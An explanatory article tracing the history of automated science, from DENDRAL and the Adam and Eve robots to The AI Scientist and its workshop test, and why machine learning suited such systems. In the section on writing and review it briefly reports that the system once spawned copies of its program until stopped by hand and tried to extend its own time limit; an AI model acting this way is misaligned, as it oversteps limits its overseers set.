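# Why end-to-end AI scientist systems first targeted machine learning research

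## What is an AI scientist system, and did machine learning really come first?

An AI scientist system is software that carries out several stages of scientific research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up, with little human help. The company Sakana AI and academic partners in Britain and Canada released one such system, The AI Scientist, in August 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented it as the first to take a project from an idea to a finished paper without human involvement. The system did research in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

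According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), several similar systems followed, and most of them also work in machine learning or data analysis. But it is only partly true that machine learning came first, because a robot was testing its own hypotheses about yeast genes years before capable language models existed. The usual explanation assumes that machine learning did come first, and attributes this to its experiments being cheap, running as code, and producing results that software can score.

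### The research loop and the words for automating it

Suppose a biologist wants to know which gene in baker's yeast carries the instructions for a certain enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction in the cell. She picks a likely gene as her hypothesis. She then grows a strain of yeast that lacks the gene beside ordinary yeast, and feeds both a chemical that the enzyme normally makes or uses. If both strains respond alike, the hypothesis seems less likely and she turns to another gene, but if they respond differently, it seems more likely and she designs a more precise test. This cycle of hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revised hypothesis is the research loop. A system closes the loop when its own results determine what it tries next.

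A biologist works in a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical materials such as cells, chemicals or DNA. A machine learning researcher usually doesn't need one, because the experiment is a program running on a computer.

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. On its own it only produces text, which can include computer code. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, in a loop that returns the results to the model so that it can plan and act over many steps. An "end-to-end" system carries out every stage from choosing an idea to finishing a paper, without a person doing any of them. Several systems fail to meet this definition only because they don't write papers.

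Developers use the phrase "AI scientist" loosely. A stricter scheme comes from Ross King, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Chalmers who led the work on three of the robots described below. His August survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), separates four classes. An AI scientific assistant supports tasks such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer, and may even draft the report, but need not act on the physical world. A self-driving laboratory selects, performs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined, usually to optimise something. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that combines scientific knowledge with the whole loop of originating hypotheses, designing and executing experiments, interpreting the results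 and revising the hypotheses.

In this scheme, King classes The AI Scientist as an agentic system, not as an AI Scientist, and gives as its main limitation that it works only in software. His reasoning is not entirely consistent. His definition allows "physical or computational execution of experiments", so the lack of a robot cannot disqualify a system. That leaves his judgement that The AI Scientist revises its ideas only in part. He also describes its domain as "simulation-only", which is odd for machine learning, because the neural network (a program of many simple connected units that adjust themselves to data) running on the computer is itself what the researcher wants to study. The only named system in his comparison that he classes as an integrated AI Scientist is his own robot, Adam. The four classes are still needed for this history because they separate kinds of system that a single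 label would group together.

### Chemistry and biology before language models

Attempts to automate scientific reasoning go back to chemistry in the 1960s. At Stanford, a group that included the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum built DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Many structures might fit a spectrum, so the program used chemists' knowledge and rules of thumb to narrow the search. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred general rules from structures and their spectra, and DENDRAL could then use those rules in its own searches (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*). According to King's Scientific American article *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, the Stanford group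 hoped to build automated instruments that could look for signs of life on Mars during NASA's Viking mission, but the technology of the day was not advanced enough.

DENDRAL reasoned scientifically about a spectrum that someone else supplied, but it neither chose nor ran experiments. BACON, a 1980s program that rediscovered known physical laws from tables of numbers, had much the same limits. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Two decades later, Sparkes and colleagues wrote that most discovery programs did not feed their results back into their models or design and run their own experiments.

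The exception they had in mind was their own project at Aberystwyth University in Wales. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, described a system that formed hypotheses about the functions of particular yeast genes, devised experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments on a laboratory robot, discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted, and repeated the cycle. The problem was small and biologists already knew the answers, so they could check the robot's conclusions. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes eight yeast strains, each lacking one gene, and nine chemicals that the robot could add to their food singly or in pairs. That makes 9 + 36 = 45 possible experiments per strain and 360 altogether. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days,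 but simulations suggested that well-chosen experiments would solve most cases in five rounds, or about ten days.

The most interesting part was how the software chose experiments. It assigned a probability to each remaining hypothesis and a price to each experiment (the most expensive chemical cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest), then looked for the experiment that minimised the expected cost of finding the correct hypothesis. King and colleagues found this strategy competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always buying the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

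This robot was an older machine than Adam, though later accounts, including King's 2026 survey, tend to treat them as the same. It consisted of a liquid handler and a plate reader. Adam was the new automated laboratory that, as Aberystwyth University's *Original Robot* records, took over the older robot's main functions from January 2006. The difference matters for the dates because the team later described the 2004 robot as only semi-automated. The *Supporting Online Material* to the team's 2009 paper reports that when Adam repeated the 2004 experiments, it ran the cycles automatically and did slightly better.

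*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) addressed questions without known answers. It reported that Adam had generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. Adam's targets were orphan enzymes, which biologists believe yeast has but whose genes they have not identified. One example was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which biochemists had studied since the 1950s without settling which yeast genes encode it.

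1. It searched a database for a gene that does this job in some other organism, and found one in the brown rat.
2. It looked for similar sequences in the yeast genome, on the principle that similar genes often share an ancestor and keep the ancestor's function. Three yeast genes came up, which gave three hypotheses.
3. It consulted a logical model of yeast metabolism to find chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme, and predicted that a strain lacking the right gene would respond to those chemicals differently from normal yeast.
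4. The robot grew the strains on plates of 96 small wells, with 24 repeats of every combination of strain and food, and measured how much light passed through each culture as it thickened.
5. Statistical software judged whether the growth curves differed by more than chance. This was hard, because biologists had already found the genes whose removal has an obvious effect.

Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes in this way, and its experiments supported 12 for which no earlier evidence existed. The team purified the proteins and ran enzyme tests by hand only for the transaminase, and the results agreed with Adam about all three genes. A public database had already listed one of the three, so the direct tests covered only two of the 12 new conclusions. The other ten rested on Adam's own growth measurements. Six of the 20 hypotheses already had good published evidence that Adam's incomplete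 database had missed, so they served as a test of the method. Adam's experiments gave only weak support to one of the six.

One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Its experiments strongly suggested that a particular gene codes for an enzyme called glutaminase. But biologists had good evidence that the gene instead helps regulate other enzymes, and this alone might explain the odd growth. The *Supporting Online Material* acknowledges that Adam's model of metabolism did not include regulation. The software therefore could not state or test the better explanation. About two years after publication, King wrote in Scientific American that no one had noted any mistakes in the results and that, as far as he knew, no one outside his group had tried to reproduce them.

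Adam still depended on people. King acknowledged in Scientific American that its hardware and software often broke down, so nobody could switch it on and come back weeks later. According to the University of Cambridge, biologists helped to build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that Adam produced knowledge no human had supplied, but that people had engineered its model, tests, search space and hardware in advance. Some critics called it a laboratory assistant. Sparkes and colleagues replied, reasonably, that laboratory assistants do not generally form the hypotheses or decide how to test them. They also acknowledged that such robots were not yet as cost-effective as human scientists.

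After Adam, the team built Eve, a robot for drug screening. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes yeast strains in which the team replaced one of the yeast's genes with the matching gene from a parasite or a human. A promising compound slows the growth of the strain with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene. Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day. In its three modes, it could screen a library of compounds one after another, retest the hits more carefully, or use the confirmed hits to choose which untested compounds to try next. In the third mode, it fitted an equation that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then picked compounds that were predicted to be active or whose activity was hard to predict, so that it didn't keep testing similar compounds.

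Eve's best-known finding came from its two ordinary screening modes, not from its learning loop. The robot found that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme from a malaria parasite. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the compound than the human one. The team ran the learning loop separately, screening 4,800 compounds at the start and then three rounds of 96 that the software selected. To estimate the savings over many more rounds, Williams and colleagues replayed screening results they had already collected. For one malaria target, the cheapest course was to test between a third and a half of the library. People defined the task, built the tests, kept the machine supplied and started some of the programs by hand.

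King describes Adam, which reasoned from explicit hypotheses, as the ancestor of AI Scientists, and Eve, which searched for good compounds, as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. As a builder of these machines, he may overstate their influence. But the dates are well established, and biology had a closed loop of hypothesis and physical experiment at least 15 years before The AI Scientist, or 20 if the semi-automated robot counts.

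### The older automation of machine learning

Machine learning researchers had already automated a narrower part of their work before language models. Anyone training a neural network must first choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much the network is adjusted at each training step, and its architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Finding good choices is tedious, so researchers long ago began using software to do it. A person lists the permitted options, and the program picks a candidate, trains a network with it, measures the error on data the network has not seen, and uses the score to pick the next candidate.

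This is also a closed loop, and a fast one, but it can search only the options that people defined. With five step sizes and four depths, the program has just 20 candidates to try. Lu and colleagues describe research automation within machine learning as having largely been a search for hyperparameters, architectures or learning algorithms inside a "hand-crafted search space". Language models had begun to widen that space to arbitrary pieces of code, though people still set the objective beforehand.

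Eve is the closest counterpart in biology to the older automation of machine learning. Both choose the next test from a list that somebody else compiled and try to find the best item without testing them all. Neither tries to explain why that item is best. Adam did propose an explanation and look for evidence against it, so the older automation of machine learning was behind biology in this respect, even though its experiments needed no robot.

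### Language models reach the chemistry bench

Researchers also applied language models to chemistry before The AI Scientist appeared. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, December 2023) introduced Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its central planner could issue commands to search the web, run Python code, read laboratory equipment manuals, and carry out an experiment. In the main test, the researchers gave Coscientist a plate of chemicals and a liquid-handling robot and asked it to perform Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two well-known types of reaction that use a catalyst to join carbon-based molecules.

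Coscientist looked up the conditions, selected the right starting materials, calculated the volumes and wrote the program for the robot. Its first program used the wrong name for a command to the heating and shaking unit, which came out after GPT-4's training data ended. It checked the manual, corrected the program and ran it. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but, as Boiko and colleagues stress, made none of the decisions.

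A second test measured whether the agent could learn from results. It had up to 20 attempts to find the reaction conditions with the highest yield, the share of starting material that becomes the wanted product. Each attempt was scored by its normalised advantage, (y − m) / (b − m), where y is the yield of that attempt, m the average yield over all possible conditions and b the best yield. Random guessing scores about 0 on average, and finding the best conditions scores 1. The agent's scores rose from one attempt to the next, and on one set of reactions they were higher than those of Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. The agent ran no physical reactions in this test; the yields came from published datasets in which chemists had already measured every combination. Coscientist thus handled real reactions in one test and improved with experience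 in another, but it did not choose its own questions in either test and, unlike Adam, did not use results from its own physical experiments to choose the next ones.

ChemCrow, another chemistry agent built on GPT-4, was already circulating as a preprint in 2023. The published version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), reports that ChemCrow planned and executed the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts using 18 expert-designed tools.

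A-Lab, also from 2023, is a self-driving laboratory for making inorganic powders. King describes it as combining computed predictions of which materials should exist, recipes from the literature, robots, automated analysis of the products, and software that used each outcome to choose the next attempt. Its builders announced dozens of new compounds. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automated analysis had misread the products and that the laboratory had not shown any of them to be new. The dispute shows that a laboratory can automate synthesis and still leave uncertain what it has made, but it doesn't change A-Lab's place in the chronology, since nobody doubts that the robots ran and that the software chose what to do next.

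### Which field came first at what

Lu and colleagues cite DENDRAL and recent work on materials, but base their claim to be first on two differences. Earlier systems explored domains whose parameters people had fixed, and they covered only some stages of research, leaving out tasks such as preparing the manuscript. Language models had already helped to write papers, but Lu and colleagues count this as speeding up one part of the work. The AI Scientist starts from a broad topic and a small working program that people supply, proposes a change to investigate, runs the experiments and writes the paper.

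The table sets the systems side by side by the stages that each one automated.

| System | Field | Hypothesis or idea | Experiment | Choice of next step from results | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL, 1960s | Chemistry | Yes, molecular structures | No | No | No |
| First robot scientist, 2004 | Biology | Yes, known gene functions | Robot, partly by hand | Yes | No |
| Adam, 2009 | Biology | Yes, unknown gene functions | Robot | Yes | No |
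| Eve, 2015 | Drug screening | Only predictions of activity | Robot | Yes | No |
| Hyperparameter and architecture search, before 2024 | Machine learning | Only options from a fixed space | Computer | Yes | No |
| Coscientist, December 2023 | Chemistry | No, people set the goal | Robot, plates moved by hand | Only on stored data | No |
| A-Lab, 2023 | Materials | Only recipes for chosen targets | Robot | Yes | No |
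| The AI Scientist, August 2024 | Machine learning | Yes, within a broad topic | Computer | Yes | Yes |

The first systems to run a closed loop of hypothesis and physical experiment worked in a narrow domain of biology. Machine learning was the first field for systems that use language models to go from an open-ended idea to a paper. People who simply say that AI scientists began with machine learning are thinking of the language-model systems and have probably not heard of the biology ones.

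The last column matters a lot here, perhaps more than it should. Scientists communicate findings through papers, but a fluent paper can report a bad experiment. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey that grades research systems from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (the system needs no one for routine work), puts The AI Scientist at L2, where the software executes the research and people still have to judge whether the results are valid and new. On that scale, automating more steps does not by itself earn a higher grade. Adam's conclusions also needed checking, and the team checked some of them at the bench.

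The term "open-ended" also needs qualifying, because King considers the insights of such systems largely incremental and closely tied to their starting code. Even so, The AI Scientist needed far less preparation than Adam. Adam depended on a logical model of some 1,200 yeast genes and a purpose-built laboratory the size of an office cubicle to investigate how genes affect the growth of microbes. Lu and colleagues applied The AI Scientist to three areas of machine learning, and for each they had to prepare only a small working program.

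## How did The AI Scientist turn an idea into a paper?

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist started from a code template, a small working program that trains a simple model and measures how well the model does. Lu and colleagues published one case in detail, including the idea, the code and the numbers. That case is a paper on "adaptive dual-scale denoising" in diffusion models, which most people know as image generators.

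### The starting program

A diffusion model turns random noise into something that resembles its training data. During training, software adds noise to real examples in small steps until nothing recognisable is left. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy example and the step number. To make something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

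The examples in this template were not images but single points on a flat surface, each with two coordinates. Four datasets of 100,000 points traced a circle, a line, two interleaved crescents ("moons") and a dinosaur. A noisy point at step t is

x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

where x_0 is the real point, ε is random noise, and a_t falls while b_t rises over 100 steps. The network outputs a guess ε̂, and training makes the average of (ε − ε̂)² as small as possible. If this works, 10,000 generated points should together look like a dinosaur.

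The template then computed an automatic metric, one that needs no human judgement. This was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points differs from that of the real ones. If the surface were divided into cells, each with a share p of the real points and a share q of the generated points, the divergence would be the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all cells. For example, if two cells each held half of the real points, but the program put three quarters of its points in one and a quarter in the other, the divergence would be 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21. A perfect match scores 0, so lower is better. The template instead estimated the divergence from the distances between neighbouring points, without using cells.

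Lu and colleagues adapted this template from a public program, tuned its settings, and added plotting code and a blank conference paper with section headings. They prepared two other templates in much the same way, one for training a small language model on Shakespeare and other text, and one for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to answer new examples correctly long after memorising its training examples.

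### Ideas and the check for novelty

The language model received the template's code, a list of the ideas so far, and an instruction to act as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish. For each idea, it had to supply a title, a plan of experiments, and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It could revise the idea over three rounds. The prompt also included a warning that no other data would be available and an instruction to give cautious, realistic scores.

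*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, Nature, March 2026), which covers both versions of The AI Scientist, reprints the ideas from one grokking run. The human-written example that started the run has scores of 6, 4 and 4. The model's last eighteen ideas have only 8s and 9s, which makes the scores almost useless for choosing between them.

The dual-scale idea came up in the sixth round of the diffusion run, with scores of 9, 8 and 8. A diffusion model has to get both the overall shape and the fine detail right, and the proposal gave each task its own branch of the network. The plan listed the code to change, the comparison with the original program, the metric and some new plots.

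The model then checked whether each idea was novel. It could send up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers, and read the abstracts of the top ten results each time. In the grokking run, for example, it rejected a proposal to treat grokking as a phase transition. But the same model generated and assessed the ideas, and it classified the great majority as novel.

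### Changing the code and measuring the result

The AI Scientist edited programs through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model. Aider planned up to five experiments and ran them one at a time. If a program crashed or ran past its time limit, the system returned the error to Aider, which could try up to four more times. After each successful experiment, Aider read the results, added notes to a journal and used them to plan the next experiment.

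For the dual-scale idea, Aider replaced the single network with two. The "global" network received the point as it was. The "local" network was supposed to receive an enlarged version, which an extra layer made by turning the two coordinates into four numbers (a coding error largely defeated this). A third, smaller network looked only at the step number t and produced two weights that add up to 1. The program then combined the two predictions:

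ε̂ = w_1(t) · ε̂_global + w_2(t) · ε̂_local

The weights could therefore shift from one network to the other as the noise disappeared. Aider also made the program output the weights, so that it could plot them. The generated paper, which Yamada and colleagues reprint, gives these KL divergences:

| Experiment | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
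| Two networks, fixed equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Weights that change with the step | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Study of how the weights change | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Larger weight network (final version) | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The paper's main result is a 12.8% reduction on the dinosaur data, from 0.989 to 0.862. Results improved a little on the circle and line data and got slightly worse on the moons data, and training took about twice as long.

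I would not put much weight on the 12.8%.

Fixed equal weights did better on the dinosaur dataset (0.820), so the changing weights, which were the paper's central idea, cannot explain the gain there. The fourth experiment appears to repeat the third with the weights recorded, yet its dinosaur score is worse by 0.163, more than the improvement of 0.127. The template trained each version only once on each dataset, and a second run of the original program might have changed the score just as much.

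A person sometimes had to step in. Lu and colleagues describe a run in which the edited program kept launching new copies of itself until someone stopped it by hand. In other runs, when experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the program faster.

### Writing and review

Aider then edited the plotting script. The 2024 system could not view images, so Aider also described each figure in the notes. It filled in the blank paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, and was instructed to use only results from its notes. It could search the literature for up to 20 rounds to find related work and add citations. After that it cut repetition and corrected errors that stopped the document from compiling. The dual-scale paper had 11 pages and nine references, and Lu and colleagues confirmed that its main numbers matched the experimental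 logs.

Finally, an automated reviewer, a language model prompted to score papers like a conference reviewer, gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

In the full design, these reviews go into the archive of ideas and influence what the system proposes next. In practice, Lu and colleagues skipped this step and generated all the ideas first so that they could work on many papers in parallel. They saw no drop in quality. Finished papers therefore did not influence later projects, although the results of each experiment still shaped the next one within the same project.

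### How many ideas became papers

The diffusion run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 started from 51 ideas, including one human-written example. The model classified 49 as novel, 38 got through their experiments, and all 38 became papers. (The Nature paper reports 37.) Lu and colleagues ran the same test with three other language models and on the other two templates, for a total of 154 ideas per model.

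| Model | Judged novel, of 51 | Passed experiments | Completed papers | Mean automated score | Papers from all three templates, of 154 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | 72 |

DeepSeek Coder finished the most papers overall, but when Lu and colleagues read the papers, they thought Claude's were the best. Papers from DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked sections or results. GPT-4o had particular trouble with LaTeX, the papers' typesetting language. On the language-modelling template, 30 of its ideas got through their experiments but only 16 became papers. A paper counted as completed if it compiled, so these counts don't measure whether the research was sound. The novelty counts are even harder to compare because each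 model judged its own ideas.

### What the second version changed

Every new topic needed a new template, and each experiment in the 2024 system built directly on the one before, so a poor early choice could spoil the rest. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe a version that tackles both problems. It begins with a proposal that resembles the abstract of a paper, searches the literature while it forms the idea, and writes its own code from scratch. The experiments then go through four stages:

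1. The system writes a minimal program to find out whether the idea can work at all.
2. It tunes the hyperparameters until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. It carries out the main experiments until it has used up its computing budget.
4. It removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones matter, again until the budget runs out.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. It writes several programs and runs them in parallel. It can then branch from a program that crashed, using the error message to repair it, or from one that worked, trying to improve it. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best attempt, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. In the runs for the workshop test described below, the system could make up to 21 attempts in the first stage and 12 in each of the others.

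The system also repeats the best experiments with different random starting values and reports the average and the spread, which the dual-scale paper lacked. A model that can read images checks the figures, and the system marks an attempt as faulty if a plot is misleading or unlabelled. The system usually gets its data from Hugging Face, a public repository from which a program can load many datasets with one line of code.

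The second AI Scientist uses a language model to pick the best attempt, based on the metrics, training curves and plots. AIDE, an earlier program that inspired the tree search, ranks its attempts by a single number such as accuracy. According to the Nature paper, a language model also defines the AI Scientist's metrics, straight after the idea stage. Machine learning experiments produce numbers automatically, which is the usual explanation for why the field came first, but an open-ended question still requires a decision about which numbers matter.

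### The workshop test

Yamada and colleagues tested the second version by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites papers on negative results and on the limits of deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which, and could opt out of reviewing them.

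One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The successful paper was about helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, with arithmetic expressions as the test. The method penalised the network for large changes between its internal representations of successive symbols. The penalty did not help and sometimes made results worse. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better reason to expect the method to work.

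The team later found a more serious problem in the code. About 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, so the test partly measured memorization rather than performance on unfamiliar expressions. Neither of the two reviews that the team had permission to publish mentions the overlap.

The team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because the field had not yet decided whether to publish research written by AI. The paper therefore never reached the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it, though according to the Nature paper, they said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The workshop also had a lower standard than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. The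 team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Sakana AI's announcement describes the human role as supplying a broad topic and picking three papers. The supplement to the Nature paper describes a good deal more. For the successful paper, people chose one idea out of 25, one experimental run out of 8 and one draft out of 24. They checked whether the code ran without errors and matched the hypothesis, and whether the draft had broken citations or missing figures. For the paper on detecting crop pests, they chose one idea out of 136. (The 2025 report gives smaller numbers, with two batches of about 20 ideas.)

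Nobody edited the text or the code, but a researcher who has to find the one good draft among 24 is still doing some of the research. Yamada and colleagues reply, correctly, that the system would have produced the same papers without any filtering, alongside many worse ones. The test shows that the second version could produce a paper that reviewers would accept at a workshop. According to the 2025 report, the test was not designed to show how often the system could do this.

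### Newer models and more computing

In the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues also tested whether the system improves as its parts improve. They ran it with eleven language models, from GPT-3.5 to models from mid-2025, and had the automated reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the correlation was statistically significant. Those from the most recent models came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. The team also varied the number of attempts in the later stages of the tree search from 4 to 32, and scores rose as attempts increased.

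Sakana AI calls the first result a scaling law, which seems too strong. Each model wrote only three or six papers, all on the same few ideas, and the judge was a language model. The second test had six papers at each setting, each reviewed five times to produce the 30 scores behind each average. The direction of the results is still plausible, because many of the failures in 2024 were in writing working code or following a format, and language models have become much better at both.

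### What people still did

| Stage | First version, 2024 | Second version, workshop test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chose three areas | Supplied the workshop's theme and steered one batch of ideas towards practical uses |
| Starting code | Wrote or adapted a template for each area | None |
| Data | Built the datasets into the template | Listed example datasets and found data for the applied paper |
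| Ideas | Supplied one or two examples | Chose which ideas to pursue |
| Experiments | Set limits and stopped runaway programs | Set limits, checked the code and chose which runs to keep |
| Writing | Supplied a blank paper and advice on each section | Supplied the format and page limit, and chose among drafts |
| Final selection | Picked ten papers to present | Picked three papers to submit |

Both versions are end-to-end in the sense that no person carried out a stage within a single run. For the first version, people did most of their work before the run, preparing a program that was almost certain to work. The second version needed less preparation but, at least for the workshop, much more sorting of its output afterwards.

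### Other machine learning pipelines

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, January 2025) also goes from literature review to experiments to a report, but it starts from a human research idea, partly because earlier work had found that ideas from language models were often weak on feasibility and detail. Agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer then plan and run the project. The system writes its code without a template, tries up to three times to repair a program that fails, and has a language model score each working program from 0 to 1 on how well it follows the plan. It can run alone or in a "co-pilot" mode, in which people give feedback at set checkpoints (*AgentRxiv*, 2025). Schmidgall and colleagues found that this feedback improved the overall quality of the papers.

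*AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues, groups AI-Researcher with Agent Laboratory and the first AI Scientist as pipelines that pass work from one stage to the next. In this design, a mistake in the code can become a misleading result and then a confident claim in the paper. Later systems have tried to catch such mistakes through search, shared memory and criticism between agents. ScientistOne, one of the newer pipelines in the survey, still goes from idea to paper in sequence but adds a chain of evidence intended to catch invented citations and results that nobody can reproduce.

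## How much time and money does a machine learning experiment save?

All the training for the dual-scale paper, five experiments on four datasets each, took less than 24 minutes. Measuring how tightly a few small antibodies bind to their target takes a protein laboratory about two weeks, plus the time to order the DNA. Speed and low cost are one advantage of machine learning for an AI scientist system. Another is that the experiment is itself a program, so a language model can write it, run it, repair it after an error message, copy it and run it again.

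Experiments that run entirely in code can still be expensive. Some materials science simulations, for example, take hundreds of processor-hours. Machine learning experiments also lose much of their cost advantage when the neural networks are large.

### What the 2024 runs cost

Lu and colleagues report that each run of about fifty ideas took about 12 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia processors widely used to train neural networks, or about 96 processor-hours in total. The diffusion run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 38 papers, so each paper took about 2.5 processor-hours, including the time spent on failed ideas.

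The language model cost about $250 for that run, or $6.60 per paper, while Lu and colleagues give an overall figure of $10 to $15 per paper. Claude's other two runs cost about the same but produced only 20 and 25 papers, at $12.50 and $10 each, which is within that range. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Over the three templates, a paper cost about $20 with GPT-4o and about 33 cents with DeepSeek Coder.

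These prices leave out the cost of computing. Lu and colleagues say that most of the cost was model fees and call the cost of running the experiments negligible. The DeepSeek figures confirm that the totals exclude it. A whole run cost about $10, which could cover 96 hours on an H100 only if the processor cost at most ten cents an hour.

The real price is much higher. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026), a study of agents that train language models, uses $3.49 an hour, the median rental price across 41 cloud providers in October 2026. *AIProver* (2026), a study of agents that write mathematical proofs, uses Amazon's list price of $6.88 an hour. At those rates, the 96 hours would cost $335 or $660, which adds $9 or $17 to the cost of each of the 38 papers. Prices in 2024 may have been different, but computing would probably still have cost more than the language model did.

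Calling the cost "negligible" is therefore too strong, at least for anyone who has to rent the machines. Lu and colleagues' description is still partly defensible, because the experiments left the processors idle much of the time and cheaper ones would probably have taken about as long. Even at Amazon's price, the total is only about $24 per paper.

The experiments ran quickly because people had chosen small ones. The template that trains a language model on Shakespeare finishes in a few minutes. The original diffusion program needed about 37 seconds per dataset, and the final dual-scale version about 75. The system also stopped any experiment that ran for more than two hours. Lu and colleagues kept the experiments small to save computing, and they don't regard the small scale as a limit of the method.

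The system ran so few experiments per idea that it could rarely make a fair comparison between networks of the same size or with the same amount of computing, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this often led to wrong conclusions. The dual-scale paper, for example, compares a pair of networks with a single network, so some of its improvement may come from having a bigger model.

### An experiment that consists of code

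When a program crashes, the computer usually reports which line failed and why. A language model can read the message, change the line and try again within seconds. Lu and colleagues forgot to create the results folder in their grokking template. In every run that produced a paper, the model hit the resulting error and fixed it without help.

Failures in a wet lab tend to be less informative. *Surface Plasmon Resonance (SPR) Workflow for Comparative Analysis of Nanobody Variants* (Díaz‐Galicia, Gutu and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for producing small antibodies in bacteria and measuring how well they bind. If the bacteria make little or no protein, the frozen stock may be too old, the bacteria may have lost the added DNA, the growing conditions may be wrong, or the cells may not have broken open properly. The low yield alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, and repeating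 the growth step takes days.

Machine learning experiments are also easier to repeat, because a program and its data contain nearly everything another computer needs, whereas written descriptions of laboratory work often leave out important details. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The researchers could not design a full protocol for any of the experiments from the original paper alone. Even one of the better descriptions omitted the catalogue numbers of materials and how densely the cells were growing at a key step.

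For 70% of the experiments, the team had to ask the original researchers for a key material, such as a cell line, that no company or repository supplied and that had to be physically shipped. Reviewers approved the protocols in advance, but 67% of them needed changes once the work began. Some of the difficulty didn't come from the physical nature of biology, since the original researchers could have shared their data but shared none for 68% of the experiments. In the end the team completed 50 experiments.

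Once a program works, rerunning it takes only processor time, as when the second AI Scientist repeated its best experiments. A biologist has to grow more cells to repeat an experiment.

However, many mistakes don't cause a crash, so they produce no error message. The faulty enlargement step in the dual-scale network ran without crashing, and so did the workshop paper's test on examples that were also in its training data. Lu and colleagues advise people to check the code by hand before they trust a result.

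They also argue that their approach could work in almost any field that has an adequate way to run experiments automatically, which programmable laboratories try to provide. *AutoResearch AI* surveys many systems and similarly concludes that automation has advanced faster where software can read the research materials and replay the work.

### How good did the coding have to be?

Machine learning experiments were cheap enough for automatic hyperparameter search long before 2024, so low cost cannot explain why The AI Scientist appeared when it did. It appeared then because language models had become good enough at writing and editing code.

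At the time, the coding assistant Aider could solve 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from the code-sharing site GitHub. Lu and colleagues wrote that this reliability, together with their own additions, made it possible for the first time to fully automate machine learning research.

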